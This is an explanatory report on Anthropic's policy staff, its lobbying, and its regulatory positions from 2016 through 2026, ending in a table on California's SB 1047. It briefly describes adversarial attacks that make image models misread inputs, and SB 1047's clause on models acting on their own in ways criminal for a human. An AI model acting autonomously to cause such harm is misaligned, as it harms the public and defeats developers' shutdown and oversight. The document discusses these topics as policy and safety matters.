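# Anthropic's policy leaders and their positions on AI regulation

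## Who speaks for Anthropic to governments

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models. Seven people founded it in 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

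Anthropic's co-founders together hold one share that carries 50.1% of the vote, so outside investors did not gain control, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose task is to hold the company to its public mission, has another share that elects four of the seven directors. Among the company's policy leaders, Jack Clark is a co-founder, and Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar was a trustee until he joined the staff. Anthropic also has a large financial interest in government policy. It has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and a law that delayed its models or closed off some of its customers would make those commitments harder to meet. This interest is relevant even when the company asks for regulation.

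Five senior people present Anthropic's views to governments. Cuéllar, chief global affairs officer since August 2026, has the broadest role. Sarah Heck runs public policy, Michael Sellitto runs global affairs, and Tarun Chhabra runs national security policy. Clark ran policy until March 2026 and now leads Anthropic's institute for research on AI's effects on society.

### Four terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. The term is too vague for a statute, because a company has to know in advance whether the law will cover the model it is about to train. Legislators have therefore often used a *compute threshold*, which applies the law to models trained with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations, for example 10^26. A supercomputer doing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to reach that number. The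 threshold is convenient because developers can estimate the count before training starts, but the count is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. As training methods improve, a new model below the threshold may match an older one above it.

Some laws add a revenue test to exempt small firms from the heavier duties. The Daily Herald reports that Illinois's Senate Bill 315 of 2026 sets thresholds of $500 million in revenue and a very large amount of computing. According to Latham & Watkins' client note *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers must adopt and publish a framework for managing risks, issue transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and register with state regulators. California and New York have similar laws, but Illinois was the first state to also require developers with more than $500 million in revenue in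 the preceding year to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance annually.

All of these are state laws, and Congress could override them. States may regulate most subjects on their own authority, but under the Constitution a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, which is called *preemption*. Congress can preempt state laws by replacing them with a national standard, or by forbidding states to act without putting anything in their place. One provision of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Trump administration's 2025 tax and spending bill, would have suspended state AI laws for ten years. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* notes that the provision failed. Someone who says they favour preemption may therefore want either a single national set of rules or no rules at all.

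*Export controls* are federal rules on which goods and technologies may go to which countries or people. The executive branch can tighten or relax them without a new act of Congress, so they are quicker to impose and easier to reverse than legislation. In AI they have mostly covered the advanced chips used to train frontier models. In 2026 the Trump administration also applied them to models, with a directive that temporarily barred Anthropic from selling its two strongest, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreigners, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard.

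### Jack Clark and the Anthropic Institute

Clark began as a journalist. He became policy director at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, where he was head of policy until 11 March 2026. On that day, Anthropic announced that he would become head of public benefit and lead the Anthropic Institute, a new research body inside the company.

The Institute took over three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research follows its effects on jobs and the wider economy. By its launch, the Institute had also begun work on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system. Matt Botvinick, formerly a senior director of research at Google DeepMind, joined to lead the work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University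 of Virginia, studies how AI could change the nature of economic activity, and Zoë Hitzig, who came from OpenAI, links the economic research to model training.

Anthropic's case for keeping all this in the company is that only the builders of frontier systems have certain information about them, and that the Institute can report it candidly. The argument has some merit, since the Frontier Red Team can examine a model months before anyone outside sees it. But outside researchers without that access cannot repeat the tests and must take much of the work on trust. Anthropic also expects the Institute's findings to inform how the company acts, and the man in charge of them made its political case until the day he took the job. This does not make the research wrong, but it means a legislator may receive both the evidence and the argument for a policy from the same company.

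Clark still worked on government matters in his new post. In April 2026 he told the Semafor World Economy Summit in Washington that Anthropic was in talks with the Trump administration about its Mythos model, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job*.

### Sarah Heck and the policy team

Heck took over the role Clark gave up. Under President Obama, she led policy on global entrepreneurship and public diplomacy at the National Security Council, the White House staff for foreign and security affairs. She was then head of entrepreneurship at Stripe, a payments company, before joining Anthropic as head of external affairs. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence*, her promotion came with plans to triple the policy team and open a permanent office in Washington that spring. The federal affairs staff already included registered lobbyists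 from both parties.

Her team covers model safety and transparency, export controls, infrastructure investment, what Anthropic calls democratic leadership in AI, and "energy ratepayer protections", which means keeping the cost of powering data centres off other people's electricity bills. A spokesperson gave Axios a similar list and added a "clear" federal framework for AI regulation. The word "clear" leaves open the hard question of whether the framework would preempt state laws.

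The team's work has since expanded to electoral politics. On 3 April 2026, Anthropic registered AnthroPAC, an employee-funded political action committee that backs candidates of both parties who are active on AI policy. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* that the company would also advise candidates from both parties on AI policy ahead of the 2028 presidential election.

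### Michael Sellitto and Tarun Chhabra

Sellitto and Chhabra also worked at the NSC, so three of the five leaders share that background. Sellitto was there first, as director for cybersecurity policy from 2015 to 2018, under Obama and then Trump. He led American diplomacy on cybersecurity and promoted an international framework for strategic stability in cyberspace, according to *Michael Sellitto*, his biography at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where he is an adjunct fellow. Before joining the NSC, he was a special assistant to two deputy secretaries of state, William Burns and Antony Blinken, whom he advised on South and Central Asia and on cyber policy. He later became founding deputy director and first staff member of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), and then head of global affairs at Anthropic. He also sits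 on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the large AI developers.

Chhabra came to Anthropic from the Biden White House, where he was deputy assistant to the president and the NSC's coordinator for technology and national security from 2021 to 2025. Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* credits him with leading the development of American policy on export controls, inbound and outbound investment controls, and data security. He also coordinated strategy for technology competition with China and conducted diplomacy on these matters with allies, including Japan, South Korea, India and the EU. Before that, he was a speechwriter to the secretary of defense and a fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and ran a project on international order at the Brookings Institution. He is now Anthropic's head of national security policy. He is also a visiting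 fellow at the Hoover Institution, according to USCC's *Tarun Chhabra*, a biography by a commission that advises Congress on China.

One of Anthropic's advocates for strict chip controls helped design the controls that the Biden administration put in place. Few people outside government know the subject as well as he does, but a sceptic in a Republican administration may see the company's position as a continuation of Biden's policy.

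### Tino Cuéllar and the August 2026 appointment

On 4 August 2026 Anthropic named Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy, strategic international engagement and government relationships worldwide. He is the most senior public figure of the five. He was a justice of the Supreme Court of California, where he wrote opinions on technology and privacy, among other matters. He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institution with scholars in 20 countries, until July 2026. He also directed the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies at Stanford, and he remains a professor at the university's law school. He served in the White House and in federal agencies under three presidents, and he co-chaired a bipartisan task force on nuclear proliferation.

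Cuéllar also co-led the California working group on frontier AI, whose 2025 study informed SB 53, a state law that Anthropic endorsed. In January 2026 he became a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and seven months later he left it to join the company's management. A critic could object that he advised on the law, then oversaw a company subject to it, then became an executive there. He joined the Trust after the study, but that answers only part of the concern, because the Trust elects most of the board and is meant to be independent of the people he now works with.

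Anthropic chose Cuéllar partly for diplomatic reasons. He took the job during a dispute with the Trump administration, which had blacklisted the company's technology at the Pentagon, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the company had chosen a consensus builder. Cuéllar had been a special assistant in Obama's White House, an unusual background for someone trying to win over Trump's. Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass and a friend of Cuéllar's, predicted in the Business Standard report that he would be open-minded about the administration's positions and eager to understand the source of any disagreement. Cass's prediction is weak evidence because he is a friend, but the lunches he and Cuéllar convened for people of both parties give it some support.

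### Lobbyists and other envoys

A second tier of staff handles day-to-day contact with legislators. Anthony Cimino leads federal affairs. Lobbying disclosures compiled by Legilist name him as a lobbyist for Anthropic and show that he worked for the Financial Services Committee from August 2007 to February 2012. One of his colleagues on the list worked for Derek Kilmer, then a Democratic congressman, and another worked in Trump's White House in 2020, which supports the claim that the team draws on both parties. Anthropic's job posting *Head of U.S. Federal Government Relations* describes the group's top job as running the federal programme and "winning on critical AI policy, legislation, and regulation".

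Lobbying spending has grown with the staff. Anthropic reported spending $100,000 in the first quarter of 2024 and $220,000 in the third, according to Legilist. The Daily Beast reported that the quarterly figure had reached $1.1 million by the end of 2025.

Cesar Fernandez heads relations with state and local governments across the United States, and regional leads work with him. Beauclarine Thomas covers the Northeast, where New York passed one of the first laws on frontier models. According to MassINC's *Beauclarine Thomas* (2026), she was previously Meta's state policy lead for the Mid-Atlantic and negotiated key amendments to New York's RAISE Act and to an AI bill in Connecticut. Anthropic's job posting for a regional lead in the same territory listed running "state policy campaigns" among the duties.

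Other executives deal with governments without belonging to the policy team. Teresa Carlson, who built up the public sector business of Amazon's cloud division, became global head of public sector in July 2026. She works to get governments to adopt the technology, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic taps Microsoft, AWS alum Teresa Carlson to lead public sector work*, so she speaks to officials as customers. When Anthropic appointed a new general counsel in August 2026, the previous one moved to a job coordinating with international governments, according to Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel*. Sellitto and Cuéllar also work with international governments.

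In the summer of 2026 Tom Brown, the chief compute officer, led the negotiations that ended the export controls on Anthropic's models. On 15 September he spoke by video with the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about AI safety. *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*, a Bloomberg story in the Straits Times, calls him "the face of the company in Washington". Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced Cuéllar as the head of its relationships with governments. At least with this administration, access seems to have depended less on job titles than on who had already struck a deal with it.

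### Who reports to whom

Only two reporting lines are clear. Cuéllar reports to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, a spokesperson told Reuters in August 2026. Heck also reported to her in March, on taking over public policy. Cuéllar's brief now covers Heck's subject as well as those of Sellitto and Chhabra, so all three would naturally report to him, but Anthropic did not say that they would. Its August announcement mentions none of them, and Heck may well still report to Daniela Amodei. The March announcement gave Clark a title and an institute but named no superior.

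Sellitto appears to have kept his job through the August change. CNAS still listed him as head of global affairs in November 2026, though think tank biographies can be out of date. His title resembles Cuéllar's, but Cuéllar's includes "chief" and is the more senior. The Aspen Security Forum listed Chhabra as head of national security policy in July 2026, a few weeks before Cuéllar arrived, so the listing doesn't show whether he kept the title after the reorganisation.

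### Company positions, essays and personal remarks

Anthropic takes a company position when it makes a statement about a particular bill or policy, either in its own name or through an official who speaks for it. In April 2026 the Illinois legislature was considering SB 3444, a bill to shield frontier developers from liability even where their models contributed to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI supported it. "We are opposed to this bill," Fernandez told Fortune (2026), and Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish certain information. When the Illinois House later passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, Fernandez welcomed it in a statement to the press, and OpenAI also supported the bill. It is easy to hold a company to statements like these because anyone can read the bill and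 notice if the company later changes its position. But each statement applies to one version of a bill, so an amendment can turn support into opposition without any change of principle.

A chief executive's essay gets more attention than a lobbyist's statement on a state bill, but it commits the company to less. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for government regulation and for pacing, the company's word for slowing frontier development enough for safety work to keep up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI quickly embraced the essay, and Trump dismissed the fears behind it as a hoax. But the essay argues for a general direction, so a legislator cannot learn from it whether Anthropic will support a particular section of a draft law. Still, Amodei's essays can become the company's view when the company uses them. When Anthropic explained why it was founding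 the Institute, it pointed readers to his earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, for the kind of powerful AI it expects.

Personal remarks are the hardest to attribute. While he was still head of policy, Clark published "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", a personal essay that warned about unpredictable AI systems. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, called it fearmongering that was damaging the market for AI start-ups, according to the Washington Examiner. Sacks treated the essay as more than one man's worries, and he had some reason to, because a head of policy's fears will probably shape what he lobbies for. But Anthropic had not issued the essay, so quoting it as a company position would misattribute it. Sellitto's case is less clear. CNAS lists an article under his name, *Pacing AI without Washington*, which the byline presents as his own work but which takes its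 subject from the chief executive's essay. It is safest to attribute such a piece to Sellitto, and to attribute its argument to Anthropic only where the company has made the same argument in its own name.

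## Early proposals for government testing and monitoring, 2016 to 2023

In 2016, the year he left journalism for OpenAI, Clark started *Import AI*, a weekly newsletter on AI research and policy that he continued after co-founding Anthropic. A typical issue summarises a handful of new research papers, explains why each matters, and ends with a short science fiction story by Clark. His explanations often cover things a government could measure, such as the computing power used to produce a result. Like his essays, the newsletter is his own work and does not commit his employer to any position.

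At OpenAI, Clark worked on how a laboratory should handle systems that people could misuse. He and Dario Amodei co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) with 24 others. The report described how AI could make attacks cheaper and more effective. A year later, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for nine months because it feared misuse, and Clark helped defend the decision in public. Some researchers thought the company was exaggerating the danger. No public body had the expertise or authority to settle the dispute, so OpenAI decided alone.

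### A market in regulators

Clark set out a way to fill that gap with Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto who was also affiliated with OpenAI. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, start from an imbalance of resources. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in its 2017 financial year, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. Public agencies would struggle to keep up with companies on that scale, and self-regulation would leave the decisions to firms with a conflict of interest. Clark and Hadfield therefore proposed that private specialists do the regulating, under public control, in five steps:

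1. The government decides what result it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Companies and non-profits develop ways of achieving that result and apply for a licence to regulate. To get the licence and keep it, they have to show the government that their methods work.
3. Every developer that the law covers must buy oversight from one of these licensed regulators. It can choose which one, and it can switch.
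4. The regulator sets the detailed requirements and checks that the developer meets them. It can demand data, carry out audits and impose fines.
5. The government audits the regulators' results. It can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

The paper illustrates this with delivery drones. A drone that steers by camera is vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to a system's input that make it misread the scene. In a well-known demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with almost complete confidence. In the paper's example, Los Angeles and San Francisco both want drones that resist such attacks, and each city sets a limit on how often attacks may succeed. Los Angeles licenses Regulator A, San Francisco licenses Regulator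 B, and each city accepts the other's licence.

A delivery company that flies in both cities can now buy from either regulator. If it picks A, A tests the drone's model against attacks the company has never seen, and may also help train the model to withstand them. B can try to win the company over with a cheaper training method, provided the drones still meet the cities' limit. If the company switches, the rules could make A hand over its test sets and results to keep the cost of switching low. Meanwhile, the cities audit both regulators and may try to break into the drones' software themselves.

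Regulators in this market compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because all of them have to meet the same public standard, and nobody has much reason to exceed it. Clark and Hadfield suggest rewarding a regulator that raises the standard, for example with temporary exclusive access to part of the market, but a government would then be limiting the competition the scheme relies on.

### Capture and lenient regulators

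A private regulator is funded by fees from the companies it oversees. If it is strict, it may lose clients, and a developer with a risky product has an incentive to look for a lenient one. Clark and Hadfield discuss a similar case, that of American credit rating agencies. The agencies originally earned their money from investors, who wanted accurate ratings. In the 1970s they began to charge the organisations whose bonds they rated, while financial regulators were writing the ratings into their own rules. The agencies later gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. After errors damaged its reputation, Standard & Poor's recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

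Clark and Hadfield reply that the credit rating agencies had almost no supervision. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the agencies without overseeing them and shielded them from lawsuits, and in 2006 Congress forbade it to regulate their methods. In a regulatory market, the government would measure outcomes and could revoke regulators' licences. It might have 5 or 10 regulators to watch instead of 1,000 developers, and each regulator would gain by exposing a competitor that cheated. Clark and Hadfield also warn that a government must be able to revoke a licence without halting the market, because ratings had become so embedded in financial rules that no agency believed it would lose its approved status.

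These replies depend on a capable government, which Clark and Hadfield say is missing. They concede that "regulation is only as good as the capacity and willingness of governments to regulate". They illustrate the problem with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of its safety certification to manufacturers' own employees. An official inquiry found that one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 of these employees and had reviewed the work of 9 of them in a year. An independent regulator would have removed the conflict of interest inside Boeing, but someone would still have had to oversee that regulator.

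The paper gives two more hopeful examples. Since 2017, medical device makers have been able to hire one private auditor whose report five countries accept. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers to 2,711 in under two years. An auditor would find it harder to capture five governments than one, though the paper says it was too early to tell how well the audits worked. England and Wales have let several approved bodies regulate lawyers since 2007, but a solicitor cannot easily move to the barristers' regulator without retraining, so little competition has developed.

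Frontier models are a harder case than drones. Only a few companies build them, and according to the paper, two or three developers could hardly sustain a competitive market in regulators. Outcomes are also difficult to specify. A city can count successful attacks on drones, but nobody can set a useful target for the frequency of AI-assisted pandemics, so a government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead.

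Clark and Hadfield returned to the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which also argues that private regulators would learn from the scientists and compliance staff who see problems first. Legislators have since taken up parts of the idea. California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, but certification was optional and would have given developers some protection in court. The Illinois law of 2026 requires an annual audit of the largest developers, but the auditor cannot write its own requirements. Anthropic's draft federal bill of 2026 also provides for independent evaluators.

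### Measuring AI as governments measure inflation

Clark's next proposal asked for much less. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, who had just moved to Anthropic, called on governments to measure AI systems and research continuously, as they already measure inflation and road traffic. The paper proposes no licences or bans. Whittlestone and Clark argued that new systems catch governments off guard because officials lack detailed, timely information about AI, and that unless this changes, hurried and badly informed laws will follow.

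Whittlestone and Clark's main example was facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial systems performed inconsistently across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tested more than 100 systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. Both studies tested systems at a single point in time, but companies update these products often. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test the systems on the market continuously and publish rankings, so that buyers could avoid the worst ones, companies would have a reason to improve their products, and officials would notice if an update broke the rules.

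They also wanted governments to track the inputs to AI progress, above all computing power. A language model's capability depends heavily on the computation used to train it, so an agency that knows who is using very large amounts can tell who is likely to produce the next powerful system. The idea reached government in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the California and New York laws passed that year use the same number to define a frontier model.

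The proposal deliberately limited governments to examining what an ordinary customer could buy, without seeking access to companies' internal technology. This made the idea easier for industry to accept, but it meant that officials would first test a model after its release, when any harm might already have begun.

Whittlestone and Clark worried most that a government would set up a measurement office that nobody consulted. They recommended starting with small pilot projects, each for a department with a definite question, such as which jobs AI was changing. They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would pay for the measuring themselves, in ways that suited "narrow commercial interests". Five years later Anthropic set up its own institute to study the effects of AI, which fits the prediction that companies would pay for the measuring. It is harder to judge whether the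 institute's work suits narrow commercial interests, because few outsiders can check it.

Clark already had some experience with the alternative. He and Sellitto, who was then at Stanford, had helped write the 2021 edition of the *AI Index*, an annual collection of data on AI research and its uses, and the paper drew on its figures.

### The United Nations and the Senate, July 2023

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI a subject for heads of government. In July 2023 Anthropic took part in three public events within eight days. On 18 July Clark briefed the UN Security Council at its first formal meeting on AI, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Britain, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. The other expected briefers were the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

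In *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (2023), Clark's main message to the UN Security Council was that governments "cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private sector actors". He asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of labour that companies can sell at the speed of a computer, and argued that whoever sells it will gain political influence. Governments can hold these companies to account only if they can test what the systems do, he said, but no standards for such tests existed, which gave companies an information advantage over officials. He said that any sensible regulation would start with evaluation, and that neglecting it risked regulatory capture.

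The speech proposed no new agency or treaty, so it committed Anthropic to supporting little beyond public spending on tests. In his introduction to the posted text, Clark went further, writing that solving safety without solving the concentration of power might not mean very much. He called that view "somewhat controversial" and presented it as his own.

A week later, on 25 July, Dario Amodei was much more specific before a Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) asked the United States to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on companies' servers. He wanted new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" at checkpoints during training and again before release. He also wanted public money for the science of testing, which was far less mature for AI than for cars or aircraft, with NIST in charge of the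 process.

The testing proposal went well beyond what Clark had suggested in 2021. Models would have to pass tests before they could be released to customers. Amodei acknowledged that such standards might substantially slow AI development, and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome". He added that, ideally, the standards would push companies to compete on safety instead.

Amodei's urgency came from a six-month study of biological weapons that Anthropic had carried out with outside experts. Anthropic found that models at the time could supply some of the hard steps that textbooks leave out, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected a substantial risk that, if progress continued, models would supply all the missing steps within two to three years. He described the findings only in outline and offered senators a private briefing. That was sensible given the subject, but the public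 could not check the central evidence for his proposal.

*Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing transcript, records testimony from Amodei and two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio and Russell wanted a dedicated agency. Bengio also called for licences, and Russell wanted the government to force companies to withdraw systems that broke certain rules. Amodei said he did not mind whether a new or existing agency ran the tests, as long as it happened by 2025 or 2026. When the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, asked whether companies should have to report serious incidents, all three nodded, and Amodei said he saw no conflict with innovation.

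Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, doubted that a company's good intentions counted for much. He pressed Amodei on Google's reported $300 million investment, which had bought at least 10% of Anthropic, and said that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology. Amodei replied that Google held no board seats and that the relationship mainly concerned hardware. His reply answered the question of who controlled Anthropic at the time, but not Hawley's wider point that a few very large companies were funding the whole field.

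California, New York and Illinois now require incident reporting, which Blumenthal raised and Amodei supported. None of the three states requires models to pass a government test before release. Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing was therefore stricter than the state transparency rules that Anthropic later supported.

### Voluntary commitments

On 21 July, four days before the hearing, Anthropic and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including to test their models for security risks before release and to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. Blumenthal thanked President Biden for securing the commitments, but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

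Amodei used biology tests as an example. Anthropic had spent months working with biosecurity specialists, whereas he understood that another company had used graduate students for the same job, yet both could say they had kept a promise to test. He agreed that testers needed a lot of expertise, but he warned against fixing the requirements in advance, because researchers were still discovering that tests they had trusted did not work. In his written testimony, he asked Congress to go further than the White House and make the tests mandatory.

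A profile for the Singapore Conference on AI lists Sellitto as head of geopolitics and security, a job that covered AI's effects on international relations and national competitiveness. By November 2024 he was head of global affairs, and the Paris Peace Forum lists him at a round table on 11 November that made a first assessment of companies' voluntary commitments, which is difficult to do when the only evidence comes from the companies.

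Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to evaluate advanced models. Sellitto's field includes relations with such bodies abroad. In August 2024 Anthropic agreed to give the American institute, part of NIST, access to new models before and after their release. The agreement put into practice some of what Amodei had asked of Congress, except that Anthropic could stop cooperating and the institute could not block a release.

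### The first Responsible Scaling Policy

In the absence of a law, Anthropic also wrote its own rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, meaning devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it (Anthropic, 2023). It did not cover bias, privacy or copyright, which Amodei had also wanted government tests to cover.

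The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 1 models pose no meaningful catastrophic risk. Level 2 models show early signs of dangerous abilities, which is roughly how Amodei had described the biology results. Level 3 models substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, and level 4 and above are for greater dangers. Each level has stricter requirements for safety and for protecting the model against theft. The company must test a model to determine its level, then show that the matching safeguards are in place.

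Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, highlighted the company's commitment to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever capabilities exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) later summarised the 2023 commitment as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic itself decided what level of risk was acceptable, and no outside body could enforce the commitment.

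The company told the British government that it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to adopt a written safety plan and follow it. The California and New York laws of 2025 and the Illinois law of 2026 all require the largest developers to publish such a plan.

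Legislators had practical reasons to copy this form. Amodei had told the Senate that the science of testing was in its infancy, and a law that named particular tests would soon have been out of date. A law that requires each company to write, publish and follow a plan can stay in force while the plans change. A company that already has such a plan would also find it hard to call the requirement impossible.

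Clark and Hadfield had described this kind of rule, called management-based regulation, in their survey of existing methods. A company assesses its own risks and writes a plan, and the government penalises it for having no plan or for breaking it. The drawback is that a company may write an undemanding plan or weaken a demanding one, and Anthropic itself rewrote its policy in 2026. Clark and Hadfield wanted elected governments to set the required level of safety. The state laws that grew out of the Responsible Scaling Policy specify which subjects a plan must cover but mostly let the company choose the level of safety.

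## California's SB 1047 and Anthropic's conditional support, 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. It would have made safety plans like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy compulsory and let California sue developers over them. Anthropic had until then mostly asked governments for regulation in general terms, but now it had to say what it would accept in a bill that covered its own models. It did so in two letters, one in July and one in August.

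### The bill the Senate passed

The state Senate passed SB 1047 in May by 32 votes to 1. That version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with less that the developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model above that line. This performance rule made up for the imprecision of compute thresholds, but it would also have covered more developers every year, as the performance of 2024's largest models became cheaper to reach. The Assembly, the lower house, replaced the performance rule with a cost test in the 5 June text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024). From then on, the bill covered only models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing.

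Wiener's bill dealt only with extreme harm. A model had a "hazardous capability" if it would make it much easier to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered models that would make it much easier to cause at least $500 million of damage, either through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or through a model acting on its own in a way that would be criminal for a human, and models that would do the same for other threats of similar severity.

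A developer's duties followed the life of the model:

1. Before training, the developer could claim an exemption if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. It had to certify this under penalty of perjury.
2. Without an exemption, it had to protect the model against theft, write a safety plan, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping every copy under its control. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
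3. After training, it had to test the model for hazardous capabilities.
4. Before release, it had to put safeguards in place, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.
5. For as long as the model was in use, it had to review the plan, certify its compliance every year and report safety incidents.

As with the Responsible Scaling Policy, each developer would have written its own plan. But the plan would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, and to meet state criteria. A new Frontier Model Division in the California Department of Technology would have issued those criteria, reviewed developers' certificates and advised the attorney general on possible violations.

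The Senate's version of the bill required developers to audit their own compliance, using outside auditors "as appropriate". Compulsory outside audits first appeared in the Assembly, where the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed them from 2028. The committee's version also barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who reported violations to the attorney general. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to check who their customers were and whether they meant to train a covered model, and they had to publish uniform prices.

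The state could fine a developer before its model had harmed anyone. According to the committee, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $200 million, the maximum fines would be $20 million and then $60 million. A court could also award damages or order a shutdown after actual harm or when a threat to public safety was imminent. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm that summarised the bill in July, noted that a court could even order a developer to delete its model. Anthropic's main objection was to *pre-harm enforcement*, a government's power to penalise or stop a developer before any damage has happened.

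### Anthropic's letter of July 2024

On 23 July Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which had to approve the bill next. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) declined to support SB 1047 as it stood, but promised to support it if legislators made all the changes the company proposed. It did not commit either way if they made only some.

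Anthropic agreed with what it called the bill's safety core, which was that frontier developers should have a safety plan, tell the public honestly how it works, and have an incentive to make it effective. It also said the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks by itself. But it objected to the state deciding what a good plan contained and punishing companies that fell short. Amodei and other leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and their first attempt to apply it to a product launch still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic thought a new agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily be wrong about which precautions work.

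Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would write and publish its own plan, and the state would step in before a catastrophe only in a few extreme or clear-cut cases. After a catastrophe, a court would examine the plan. If the plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the damage, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

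In the letter, Anthropic defended this shared liability by contrasting a model with a laptop. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, no court would blame the manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train a model to refuse destructive requests, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. The company took a similar view in 2026, when it opposed SB 3444, the Illinois liability shield.

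The table compares Anthropic's requests with the final bill that the California Legislature passed in August. The first six rows are Anthropic's main demands, and the rest are changes it called minor.

| Anthropic's request | Its reason | The final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to a missing or unimplemented plan, false statements about a plan, and imminent catastrophic risks | Nobody yet knows which precautions work, so the state might enforce the wrong ones | Partly. Large fines require harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general can seek a court order over any violation |
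| Let courts consider the quality of the plan after a catastrophe | Companies would have a reason to write good plans | Yes. Courts also consider how well the developer followed its plan and how the plan compares with competitors' |
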